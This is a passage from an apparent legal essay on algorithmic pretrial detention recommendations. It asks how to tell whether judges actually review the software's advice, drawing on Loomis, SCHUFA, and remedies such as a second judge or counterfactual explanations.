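Few courts will run that experiment, but mistakes can provide evidence that is easier to get. For example, the company might discover that a fault made its software count a single missed court date as three for 30 defendants, which changed its recommendations from release to detention. If the judge's files showed the correct number and the judge still followed all 30 recommendations, it is hard to believe that the judge was checking them, however many reasons the orders give.

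A substantive test would also spare the 23-year-old from having to show what influenced the judge in his own case. *Loomis* would require him to show this, and he almost certainly couldn't. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, he could rely on the pattern across all 500 cases, and the safeguards would apply to him even if this judge would have detained him anyway.

Courts can also adapt to a test based on how often judges agree with the software. If a rule treated 99 percent agreement as proof that the software was deciding, a judge could appear independent by rejecting one recommendation in 20, whether or not those recommendations were wrong. An agency might also stop keeping statistics. The test would also treat a judge who follows an open, well-tested tool because it has proved more accurate than his or her own guesses the same as one who signs without reading.

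If a court nevertheless finds that the software decided, human intervention would be one of the man's safeguards under European law, but a judge has already intervened by signing the order. Sending him back to the same judge with the same printout would probably produce the same result. He would need a second judge who decides before seeing the recommendation, or an explanation of what would have changed the recommendation. If he learned that the software would have recommended release had he missed one court date instead of two, and he was in the hospital on one of those dates, he could argue that it shouldn't count against him.
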